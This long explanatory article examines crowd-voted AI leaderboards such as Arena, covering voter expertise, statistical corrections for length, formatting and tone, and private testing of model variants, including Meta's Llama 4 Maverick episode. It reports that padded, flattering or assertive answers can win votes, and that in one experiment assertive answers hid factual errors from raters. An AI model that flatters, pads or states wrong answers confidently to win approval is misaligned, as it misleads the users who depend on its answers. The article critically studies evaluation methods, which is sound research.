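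Surge sells expert annotation, so it gains if AI companies stop trusting unpaid voters. Its two examples are clear mistakes, but Surge picked them to make its point. It gives no timing data for the two-second figure and does not explain how it chose the 500 votes. Most importantly, it does not report how often its own reviewers agreed with one another. Experts can disagree with each other nearly as often as Surge disagreed with the crowd. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), experts compared ten pairs of AI-written research reports, and two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time. If the votes Surge reviewed came from battles between similar models, a large part of its 52% disagreement with the crowd could be ordinary disagreement. The 52% figure does not establish that half of Arena's votes are wrong, but it is a reason to repeat the founders' test on current models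 and report the experts' agreement with one another beside the crowd's agreement with them.

### What a voter can check

How much voters and experts disagree probably depends a lot on the task. In Arena's web development ranking, two models each build an application from the user's description, and Zhang notes that the user can try both in the browser before voting. If a button does nothing, the user can find out by clicking it. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* describes the skill being tested as building an appealing application that works as the user intended. The user is the best judge of that, but not of whether the code is secure.

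Medical and legal advice is different, because people often ask for it when they don't know the answer. *How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong et al., 2026) analyzed 583,043 prompts from Scale AI's chat application and identified users' professions from their résumés. Healthcare professionals asked only 11% of the health questions. They asked 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders but less than 3% of those about sleep and fatigue. The application's users are not a sample of Arena's. But if Arena's users are at all similar, most votes on medical answers come from people who can judge whether an explanation is clear but not whether the treatment is right.

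*MedArena* (2026) reports on a site that runs battles like Arena's but lets only clinicians vote, using questions they submit themselves, and ranks ten models. A clinician can notice an outdated guideline that a patient would miss. But restricting who can vote produces far fewer votes. *Ideation Arena* (2026), which limited voting on research proposals to active researchers, collected just over 6,000 votes from 105 people, compared with more than nine million on Arena's text ranking.

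### Changing the electorate

Arena's solution is to keep the public vote and also rank models on subsets of it. In November 2025, it introduced Arena Expert, a separate ranking that, according to LMArena's *Studying the Frontier*, includes only the hardest prompts from expert users. Arena also publishes rankings by occupation, based on the prompts associated with each one.

The order of models was considerably different in the expert ranking. On December 1, 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.1 were nearly tied in the general ranking, with 1460 and 1465 points. On expert prompts, Opus 4.5 led by 105 points, 1545 to 1440, which means it would win about 65% of battles between the two. Models that reason at length before answering also did better on expert prompts. LMArena found that the median "thinking" model scored 15 points higher on expert prompts than in the general ranking,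 while the median for other models was 9 points lower.

It isn't clear how much of this is due to the voters. The expert ranking has both different questions and different voters, and a stronger model may gain more on hard questions whoever is judging. Writing a difficult question also doesn't prove that someone can judge the answer, since a student may paste in an exam problem because they can't solve it.

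Scale AI has better information about its voters. It runs SEAL Showdown inside a chat application for the contractors in its network, who get free use of leading models. During a conversation, the application sometimes shows a second model's answer beside the current model's, with both names hidden, and the user can vote or skip. A product manager told Bloomberg Government that voting is unpaid (*Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena*, 2025).

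Showdown's voters come from more than 100 countries, but Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an unusual population. 89% of users have a college degree, and more than half have an advanced or professional one. Their median age is 31, and only 7% are 55 or older. Scale nevertheless presents Showdown as more representative than sites full of hobbyists. Heavy voters have less influence than on Arena, since users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95% of the total. Most prompts need no more than high school or undergraduate knowledge, and only 12% involve coding.

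OpenAI's GPT-5 Chat came first when Scale AI's leaderboard launched in September 2025, followed by Claude Opus 4.1. Opus 4.1 scored 26 points lower with extended thinking than without it, partly because Scale's scores adjust for loading time. In direct battles between Claude models with and without thinking, thinking helped on difficult prompts, but these were too rare to affect the overall result. Arena Expert shows the same pattern from the opposite direction. The pattern may also be relevant to a result that Scale called surprising in November 2025, when users ranked GPT-5 significantly below other models although GPT-5 Chat had led at launch.

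Gu and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that results depend on who votes as well as on what they ask. Using 32,535 Showdown battles about coding, they ranked models separately for software engineers and for everyone else. All four Claude 4.5 models in the comparison scored much higher among the engineers. Across all topics, adding the user's profession to the statistical model significantly improved its predictions, even after accounting for the prompt's topic. Engineers may still ask harder coding questions, so the comparison does not fully separate the effect of expertise from that of difficulty.

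HUMAINE, a project of Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, does the most to balance its pool of voters. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) reports comparisons of 28 models by 23,404 people in the United States and Britain, who chose their own topics. The researchers recruited participants by age, ethnicity and political affiliation, and weighted the results to match each country's census. Each participant had to exchange at least three messages with both models, and the median conversation had six, compared with 1.3 in Arena's early data.

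Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, but the order below it depended on who was judging. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In Britain, the same age groups ranked it second and tenth. A site with mostly young visitors would have ranked it higher than the general public would.

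By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models, and Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how individuals judge. This is compatible with the shifts in rank, because a slight tendency shared by thousands of people can reorder models that are almost level. A change of two percentage points in win rate equals about 14 Arena points, enough to move a model several places in Arena's current top ten. Balanced recruitment therefore matters most for models with close scores, which the votes often can't separate anyway, and much less for models with a large gap between them.

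None of this shows how Arena's general ranking would look with a balanced set of voters. HUMAINE also requires longer conversations, and Showdown starts from a chat already in progress, so a model's rank could differ between sites because of the format rather than the voters. Comparisons between groups on the same site are more informative, and they suggest that age and profession both affect how models rank.

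### The case for the crowd

Users are sometimes better judges than experts. Someone who asks for a birthday poem knows better than a literature professor whether it suits their friend. The same is partly true of advice, since a patient can tell better than a doctor whether an explanation makes sense to them. The Next Web defends Arena on these grounds, as a measure of how people respond to tone, clarity and usefulness in practice. Taste is part of usefulness, so a test that leaves it out also gives an incomplete picture of a model.

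Live users also bring tasks that test designers might not think of. Most requests on MedArena were for practical help, such as interpreting guidelines, reasoning about cases, writing clinical notes and communicating with patients, rather than examination-style questions. This is a reason to collect prompts from the people who do the work, regardless of who judges the answers.

More votes help against some errors, such as random clicking, which shrinks the gaps between models without favoring any of them. But if many voters share a mistake, such as trusting the more confident answer, more votes only make the wrong result look more certain.

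Based on Prolific's data, people's taste seems better than Surge implies. Prolific had an AI model score each answer in the conversations on how well it achieved the user's goal, how long it was and how much it flattered the user. For every win by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, there were about 2.5 wins by a more effective answer that was neither. This ratio depends on the accuracy of the AI model's scores.

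The same report also has the best evidence against relying on preference alone. Reasoning models received top marks for helpfulness, completeness and trustworthiness, but ranked in the bottom half for preference. Prolific attributes this to their careful, clinical manner, saying that people prefer an answer that "feels alive". That preference is a good guide for a birthday poem, but someone asking about a drug dose would be better served by the clinical answer.

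## The effect of length, formatting and tone

Voters can prefer one answer to another even when both contain the same facts. Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. One model gives four steps in a short paragraph. The other gives the same four steps as a numbered list under a bold heading, explains why each one works and wishes the user luck. A voter sees the difference in presentation at once, but would have to try the steps on a stain to find out whether they work. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) expected paid raters to take shortcuts too, judging answers by fluency more than by facts, which take effort to check.

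As with the biology question in the founders' paper, voters who prefer the longer answer aren't necessarily making a mistake. It is hard to tell how much of their preference comes from the answer's usefulness and how much from its appearance.

On SEAL Showdown, Scale AI found that an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, while one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because better models may also write longer answers.

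### How style control works

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) introduced a correction called style control. Users had been asking why GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, ranked so high on Arena and why Claude ranked so low.

The method starts by counting four things in each answer: its tokens, headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The last three come from Markdown, the plain-text symbols that chat sites turn into formatting. For each feature, it then divides the difference between the two answers by their sum:

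(count for A − count for B) / (count for A + count for B)

This measures the difference relative to the answers' combined length. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens look about equally long, and the formula gives a gap of 0.02. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens also differ by 20 tokens, but the gap is 0.33. LMSYS then rescales the results so that the effects of different features are comparable.

The rescaled differences, z, enter the Bradley-Terry regression as extra columns beside those for the models. Each has a coefficient γ, which the regression estimates from the votes together with the models' strengths:

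P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θA − θB + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄))

The regression can estimate the effect of length because answer lengths vary from battle to battle. If models tend to do better than usual when their answers are unusually long, length gets a positive coefficient.

For example, suppose A beats B in 60% of their battles and they format their answers alike. Without the correction, the difference in strength is 0.41, or 70 Arena points. Now suppose A typically writes 600 tokens and B writes 200. The length gap is (600 − 200) / (600 + 200) = 0.5, and suppose this equals one unit after rescaling. LMSYS's coefficient for length was 0.249, so length accounts for 0.249 of the 0.41. The corrected difference in strength is about 0.16, or 27 points, so A would win 54% of battles if both models wrote equally long answers.

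A score corrected for length and formatting estimates which model voters would prefer if both answers were equally long and formatted the same way. The uncorrected score better predicts which model these voters would choose when each answers in its usual style.

### What changed in 2024

Length had by far the largest coefficient. The last column converts each coefficient into Arena points per rescaled unit.

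| Feature | Coefficient, all four features | Coefficient, formatting only | Arena points, all four features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – | 43 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 | 5 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 | 4 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 | 3 |

For comparison, 26 points separated first place from tenth on Arena in late November 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists more than tripled. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists includes part of the effect of length. On compar:IA, the French voting site, *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) found similar overlap among length, formatting and features of language such as readability and varied vocabulary.

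In *RSI Arena* (2026), a much smaller comparison with 795 votes, lists (coefficient 0.29) and bold text (0.22) had more effect than length (0.17), and headers had none. With so few votes, the order of the first three is uncertain. *WorldPM* (2025), a study of AI models trained to predict human preferences, found, as LMSYS did, that length is the main style factor.

The correction considerably changed the order of some models. These are the older shared ranks.

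| Model | No correction | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

Before the correction, the small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini shared sixth place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. Afterward, the two small models fell well behind the other two. LMSYS wrote that Llama also rose substantially, but its overall rank didn't change. On hard prompts, Llama moved from fourth to third, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from second to a tie for first.

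Claude 3 Opus gained more from the formatting correction than from the length correction, even though length had the larger coefficient. The effect of a correction on a model's rank also depends on how unusual the model's answers are. Opus apparently used much less formatting than its rivals, so even a small reward for formatting had lowered its rank by several places.

### Tone and emoji

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues published *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, which added emoji and tone to the regression. They had noticed that newer models on Arena seemed more emotionally expressive. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to label the tone of each model's side of a conversation on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

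Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of battles and negative ones in 78%. Very negative answers beat mildly negative ones in 65% of battles. The researchers attribute this to users who ask a chatbot to insult them and are disappointed when it holds back.

The coefficients suggest that tone itself has a much weaker effect. Very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029 and neutral tone −0.026, compared with 0.238 for length. Much of the 64% therefore probably comes from other differences, since the models that write cheerfully may also write longer or better answers. When length and formatting were left out of the regression, the two tone coefficients moved further from zero, to 0.042 and −0.046, so tone overlaps with them.

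Emoji made almost no difference, with a coefficient of −0.004. This contradicts part of the criticism from Surge AI, which lists emoji, bold headers and bullet points among the tricks that win votes. But the coefficient is an average over all kinds of prompts, so emoji could still help in casual chat and hurt in technical answers.

When the regression controlled for tone and emoji as well as length and formatting, xAI's Grok-3 and the experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell on the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7, which has a plainer style, rose.

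### The current version

At first, style control was a separate view of the Arena ranking. It had become the usual default by August 26, 2025, when Arena returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry model because style affected votes on search answers differently and the company wanted to study this first. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, listed the style-controlled text ranking of October 28, 2026 as Arena's default view.

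The researchers who tested tone said that Arena would soon correct for it in every category, but this doesn't seem to have happened. Arena's changelog, which starts in July 2025, doesn't mention sentiment. The votes that LMArena published that summer include token and Markdown counts for style control, but no tone labels. The correction probably still covers only length and formatting, plus the two terms that Arena added in May 2026 for answers on the left and models from the same company. If so, Arena's scores still include any advantage that a model gets from a cheerful tone.

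LMArena also reported that the style coefficients had stayed fairly stable. As of mid-2025, voters had not learned to discount long or heavily formatted answers.

### AlpacaEval's length correction

LMSYS had a precedent for its method in AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 Turbo as a judge to compare a model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. AlpacaEval's developers originally didn't correct for the judge's bias toward long answers because people showed a similar bias. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, the judge's bias could be exploited much further than people's.

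Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, set out to estimate the win rate a model would have if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted the judge's choices with three terms:

P(model beats baseline) = 1 / (1 + e^−(M + φ · tanh(d/s) + D))

M is the difference between the two models, and D accounts for the difficulty of the instruction. The middle term covers length, where d is the difference in length between the two answers and s is the typical spread of that difference. Because tanh levels off at 1 and −1, extra length hardly matters once one answer is much longer than the other. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set d to zero and average the predictions over all instructions.

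"Length-Controlled AlpacaEval" tested its correction for answer length by asking models to be as detailed or as concise as possible. The baseline model's win rate against its own ordinary answers is 50% by definition. Without the correction, it fell to 22.9% with the concise prompt and rose to 64.3% with the detailed one. With the correction, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places in the corrected ranking. Several open models fell eight or more places, which fits the suspicion that their developers had tuned them to write long answers.

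The correction also brought AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models closer to Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. Dubois and colleagues present this as a sign that the new scores reflect human judgment better, but chance could explain the improvement (p = 0.07). Arena also did not yet correct for style, so AlpacaEval was being compared with voters who favored long answers themselves. The result suggests that the AI judge was more biased toward length than people were, but not that the corrected scores are free of the bias.

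AlpacaEval estimates a separate length coefficient φ for each model. A developer can exploit this by cutting the model's answers to a few characters, except those that are very good and about as long as the baseline's. The regression then attributes the losses to shortness and predicts a high win rate at equal length. When GPT-4's answers were cut this way, the length correction raised its score from 3.7% to 25.9%. Dubois and colleagues reduced the regression's reliance on the length term, which lowered the score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score. Arena uses the same length coefficient for all models, so a single developer has much less influence over it.

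AI judges still favor long answers. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.3 places in the judges' rankings, even after controlling for which model wrote it. In six-turn conversations, the gain was three places. Longer answers also scored higher against a written marking scheme. Some of these gains could be deserved, since longer medical answers may cover more of the scheme's criteria.

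### When the correction removes too much or too little

Style control treats all extra tokens alike, so a hundred tokens of necessary warnings lead to the same deduction as a hundred tokens of padding. LMSYS acknowledged the problem and gave the example of a model that writes out its reasoning. The reasoning makes the answer longer and more likely to be right, so correcting for length removes some of the credit for being right.

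*JudgmentBench* (2026) compared answers generated to differ in quality, and the better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons. Human judges preferred the better answer only 66.9% of the time. They were clearly not just rewarding length, since always choosing the longer answer would have led them to the better one far more often. But a statistical correction can hardly separate the effect of length from that of quality in data like these, because the better answer is almost never the shorter one.

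Leaderboard designers also choose which features count as style. *MedArena*, where only clinicians vote, counts citations as style, along with length and formatting. Clinicians may prefer an answer with citations because it looks scholarly or because they can check the advice. If checking is the main reason, the style correction penalizes models for something useful.

Scale AI's correction for loading time has the same problem. Scale AI found that its users preferred answers that took longer to load, and suspects that they associate a long wait with careful work. Correcting for loading time alone moved Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking from second place to seventh. But a model that thinks for longer may also give a better answer, in which case the correction removes a deserved advantage. Correcting for length makes more sense because it counters padding, though it moved Google's Gemini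 2.5 Pro, one of the most long-winded models on the site, down three places.

Style control can also leave bias behind. In *RSI Arena*, the correlation between a model's typical answer length and its rating was 0.78 before style control and 0.72 after. The models that wrote more may have been better, or the correction may have missed part of the effect of length. The rating's correlation with progress on standard benchmarks also barely changed, from 0.73 to 0.72. One might expect it to rise if style control had mainly removed irrelevant influences, but with only ten models, a moderate improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

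The correction is probably incomplete partly because a single coefficient covers every kind of prompt. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length raised people's ratings more when the prompt was long or the conversation was about a controversial topic. Arena's average coefficient would then correct too little for those conversations and too much for simple questions. Correcting each category separately could help, as Arena recognized with its search leaderboard.

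Finally, the regression can only remove the effects of features that someone has measured. Arena's original four features don't include tables, jokes, compliments or a confident manner. A developer who knows the list can spend less effort on bullet points and more on features the regression leaves out, such as jokes and compliments.

### Experiments on style

Researchers could avoid many of these problems by rewriting one answer in several styles, checking that every version makes the same claims, and showing each version to randomly chosen voters. LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials on length and Markdown, but Arena's changelog lists none up to late October 2026. The published experiments come close to this design but don't fully match it.

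Hosking and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on tone in 2023. They gave several language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic, or with authority. Paid raters, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked each answer for factual errors. The researchers carefully checked a subset of the answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers in which the raters and the researchers each found a factual error, excluding refusals.

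| Wording | Paid raters | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. Only about 60 answers were checked for each wording, so the rise in the error rate the researchers found may partly be luck, but the gap between the two groups is too wide to explain that way. The researchers found errors in assertive answers at eleven times the rate the raters did, compared with less than twice the rate for cautious answers. Arena's voters are probably easier to mislead than these raters, since nobody pays them or asks them to look anything up.

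The instructions changed more than the wording, since cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. *A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (2026) describes a similar problem in newer models, where asking for one stylistic trait changes others. Hosking and colleagues also tested models that are now long out of date. Today's models make fewer elementary errors, but this doesn't make voters better at noticing those that remain.

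Later studies tried to control for other factors. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* accounted for the prompt, the model and the answer's position, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with 5.6 more rating points. Lists and headings were associated with 1.9 more points, and refusals or disclaimers with 2.1 fewer. In later turns, participants compared two answers from the same model, so differences in ability between models could not explain their choices. Length still had a positive effect, but its coefficient was only 1.8.

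The weights estimated from the first turns correctly predicted people's choice in only 54.8% of 17,908 later pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. An individual choice therefore depends mostly on other things. Still, a model that raised its win rate against an equal opponent by 4.8 percentage points this way would gain about 33 Arena points.

*JudgmentBench* tried to reverse the usual relation between length and quality by bringing back its original judges to compare an excellent answer with a new one written to be longer. The test could not separate a bias toward length from a response to content, because a model that has to write more usually adds content as well as words.

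Arena could add assertiveness to its regression by having an AI model label each answer, as it did for tone. But confidence is misleading only when the answer is wrong, so a correction that ignored accuracy would also penalize models for stating correct answers confidently. Someone would have to check the facts to distinguish the two cases.

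## Private testing and the publication of the best score

A company that knows what Arena's voters like can prepare one version of a model for them and release another. Meta did this in April 2025 with Llama 4 Maverick. In its launch announcement, which Willison reproduced, Meta gave an Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version took second place on Arena, but Meta released a different one for public download.

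### The Llama 4 affair

After users complained, Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles. The answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). With style control on, the experimental version fell from second place to fifth. Arena then tested the released version, which ranked 32nd on April 12.

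The drop in rank exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder noted that many models' scores differed only slightly, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same table. Still, anyone who chose Llama 4 because of its Arena score got a model that voters liked less than the one Meta had advertised. Length and formatting probably don't explain the whole difference between the two versions, since correcting for them moved the experimental version down only three places. Its tone, which the correction doesn't cover, may explain some of the rest.

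Willison (2025) quotes a statement in which Arena said Meta's "interpretation of our policy did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference, and promised to update its own rules. A Meta spokesperson, Ashley Gabriel, replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants" and that this one was optimized for chat, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate accusation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He attributed the uneven quality users reported to services that were still setting up the model.

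Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, was blunter. He told the *Financial Times* in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit" because the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results" (both quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*). LeCun was leaving to found his own company and had little reason to protect Meta. But his account goes only slightly beyond what Meta had disclosed by calling the version experimental. It confirms that Meta chose its models to get better scores, and it doesn't support the accusation about test questions.

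### Meta's 27 variants

The experimental Maverick was one of many Meta models on Arena that spring. At the end of April 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 variants there in March alone. The researchers objected that private testing, under code names and before any public score, allowed a company to publish the score of its best variant and withhold the rest.

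The study drew on records of 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Arena doesn't name private models in its public data, so the researchers also collected about 5,800 battles on the site between January and March 2025 and recorded how the models identified themselves. In that sample they found ten private variants from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Meta had 43, counting those in Arena's separate ranking for models that process images.

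Models sometimes name the wrong company as their maker, so this way of counting isn't perfect. But in its detailed reply to the study, Arena did not dispute the number of Meta variants.

Several of the researchers, including the lead author, worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. They began asking questions in November 2024 because one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in too few battles, and they learned from Arena's organizers that some companies were testing several variants privately. The study also covers access to voting data and how Arena chooses models for battles and removes old ones, but its argument about private testing is separate from these topics.

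Singh and colleagues suspect that the practice began before the period they sampled. In November 2024, Google took first place on the 14th, OpenAI on the 20th and Google again on the 21st, each time with a new model. The researchers consider it unlikely that a company could retake first place so quickly without testing several variants at once. This is plausible, but Google may instead have had its next version ready.

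### Why the best of several scores is too high

Suppose a company submits ten identical copies of a model. Each copy's Arena score is its true strength plus an error from luck in the votes. These errors average zero, but the company publishes only the highest of the ten scores, which belongs to the luckiest copy.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the best of ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high, and the best of 27 about 2. For evenly matched models, the standard deviation is about 11 Arena points after 1,000 votes, 6 after 3,000 and 3.5 after 10,000. The table shows how many points too high the best score is on average, ignoring ties.

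| Identical copies tested | Average error of the best score | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56s | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.54s | 17 | 10 | 5 |
| 27 | 2.00s | 22 | 13 | 7 |
| 50 | 2.25s | 25 | 14 | 8 |

With 3,000 votes each, the best of 27 copies would therefore score about 13 points too high, which is half the gap between first and tenth place in late November 2026. The error grows more slowly as a company adds copies. With the same number of votes per copy, going from 1 copy to 10 adds 10 points, and the next 40 copies add only about 4 more.

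In its reply to the study, Arena estimated a similar gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Ties make scores slightly less variable, which may explain part of the difference from the 14 points in the table. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena called the effect negligible because it is proportional to √(ln M / n), where M is the number of variants and n the number of battles for each. The formula is reasonable, but whether 11 points is negligible depends on how close the other models are. In late November 2026, the tenth model scored 1501. An extra 11 points would have moved it to at least fourth place if the other scores were similar to those in mid-November, when the third model scored 1511 and the fourth 1507.

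### Lucky scores and popular variants

Real variants aren't identical. Companies train them differently, and voters may like some better than others. The variant with the highest score is then probably both luckier and more popular than average. If the variants' true strengths have a standard deviation of v, the share of the winner's lead that reflects its true strength is, on average:

v² / (v² + s²)

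For example, if ten variants have true strengths with a standard deviation of 10 points and each gets 3,000 votes, the best score will be about 18 points above their average true strength. About 13 of those points are a real difference in what voters like, and the other 5 are luck.

Much of the dispute between Arena and its critics comes from mixing up these two effects. Singh and colleagues first simulated private testing by drawing variants' scores from a bell curve centered on 1200, and found a gain of about 100 points. Arena objected that the result depended entirely on the curve's chosen width, and that the simulation never used the Bradley-Terry model. In the revised paper, Singh and colleagues simulated battles, fitted that model to them, and found that testing 20 variants gained about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper still gives 100 points for ten variants.

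If each variant has thousands of votes, even the lower figure of 50 points must come mostly from the differences in strength that the researchers built into the simulation. With 20 identical copies and 3,000 votes each, luck would add only about 12 points. Arena was therefore right that neither figure measures how far luck inflates scores. The simulation shows how much a company could gain if its variants differed that much, but no public data show how much they usually differ.

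The researchers also tried private testing on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted Cohere's model Aya-Vision-8B twice, without telling Arena the entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two variants of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well enough in Cohere's internal tests to be candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

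Arena replied that the difference between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their confidence intervals overlapped, and complained that the researchers had left out the intervals. The revised paper includes them. The intervals were about ±21 points, and two identical models measured that imprecisely would differ by about 12 points on average, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But the researchers' objection was that a company can publish the higher of two noisy scores, which Arena's reply doesn't address. Arena's defense was stronger before November 2025, when models with overlapping intervals could still share a rank. Now a 17-point gain from chance can move a model up several places.

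The 38-point gap between the two larger variants is harder to attribute to luck. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, two equally strong models would end up that far apart only about 3% of the time. Voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant, so its lead would be an example of the more lasting kind of gain.

### What fresh votes can correct

New votes reduce the effect of luck. Suppose a variant's score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes because a company picked it from 50 copies. Votes cast after that choice don't share the bias, so if Arena adds 3,000 new votes and counts all 6,000 equally, the error falls to about 5.5 points. After 27,000 new votes, it is about 1 point. If Arena drops the votes from before the choice, the error disappears, but the score has a wider confidence interval until enough new votes arrive.

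Arena makes this argument in its reply and is right about the long run. But companies and reporters pay most attention to a model's score at launch, when most or all of its votes may come from private testing. Arena also explained that it had been publishing privately tested models' scores once they had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A model could therefore enter the ranking with its lucky score, and many readers would never see the later correction.

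New votes don't reduce the advantage a company gains by choosing a variant that voters really prefer. Arena sees nothing wrong with this advantage because it thinks benchmarks should help companies find their best model. In a statement reported by The Decoder, Arena's team said it is a good thing if private testing helps models suit the tastes of millions of people.

For many products this is a good argument. A company choosing between two versions of a chatbot should want to know which one users prefer, and users benefit if it releases that one. The argument is weaker when voters reward something that users shouldn't want, such as a confident tone in a wrong answer. A company that tests many variants and keeps the winner can select for such a trait without intending to. The argument also fails when the company releases a variant other than the winner, as Meta did.

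Private testing also affects comparisons between companies. In another simulation, Singh and colleagues gave one company a slightly weaker family of models and let it choose its best variant, while a company with a stronger family could submit only one. The weaker family ended up ahead. If the chosen variant really is stronger, the two published models are ranked correctly, but it would be wrong to infer that the first company builds better models in general.

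### Whether everyone had the same chance

Singh and colleagues wrote that an undisclosed policy allowed a few preferred companies to test several model variants privately. Arena answered that its rules on unreleased models had been public since March 1, 2024, and were the same for every company.

Arena was right that private testing was no secret. In April 2024, Willison (2024) quoted its rules on his blog, including "Model providers can test their unreleased models anonymously". But the passage he quoted doesn't mention testing several variants at once and publishing only one. In its reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that companies could test multiple variants, which suggests that its rules had not made this clear. A small developer who read the rules in 2024 could have learned that private testing existed without realizing that a competitor might enter two dozen models.

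Arena also pointed out it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. The researchers had found four Cohere variants, but Arena's count included image models and covered a longer period. At least those four were part of the researchers' own experiment, and Cohere had never tested privately before, so the figure is weak evidence of how much Cohere would normally have tested. It does show that Arena didn't reserve private testing for the largest companies. Larger companies also have more variants to test, as Arena noted, so they would use private testing more even if every company had equal access.

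Neither side has shown whether Arena ever refused a small developer private testing. The lack of academic models in the sample is consistent with unequal access, but academic laboratories may also have had nothing to test or may not have known that private testing was available.

Singh and colleagues kept their main conclusion after revising the paper. When they presented it later in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they again listed private testing and "handpicking scores" as their first finding and repeated the result with the identical copies.

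### Arena's rules on private testing

Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish the score of every variant, including private ones, and set a public limit on how many a company can test at once, for example three. They accepted that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. If each copy received 3,000 votes, testing three copies instead of 27 would reduce the average error from luck from 13 points to about 5. A company could still test successive batches of three, so the limit would work only if Arena also published every score.

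Arena adopted neither recommendation, but it did change its rules. By mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* explicitly allowed all companies to test multiple variants. In its reply to the study, Arena had also promised that if a company tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes came in after release. On September 18, 2025, Arena introduced a "preliminary" label for every model that a company tests anonymously and then releases. The label is broader than the original plan because it has no ten-model threshold, but it is also vaguer, since it stays until there are "enough" new votes and Arena no longer gives a number.

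The 2026 rules address the Llama 4 problem more directly. Normally, Arena ranks only models that are available to the public. It makes an exception for early releases on its own site if the company meets the conditions in Arena's policy of April 30, 2026. The company must publicly promise to release the model within two weeks of the score, confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and keep the model available to Arena for at least 30 days. If the released model differs from the tested one, Arena removes it from the ranking until a retest is possible.

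Under these rules, Meta could not have kept a ranking for an experimental version that it never released. But Arena can't see inside a model that runs on a company's own servers, so it relies mainly on the company's word. The April policy also let companies choose a public model's system prompt, the hidden instructions that the model receives before the user's message. A company could use one to make answers longer or friendlier without changing the model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a later version of the policy, omits that permission but doesn't forbid the practice.

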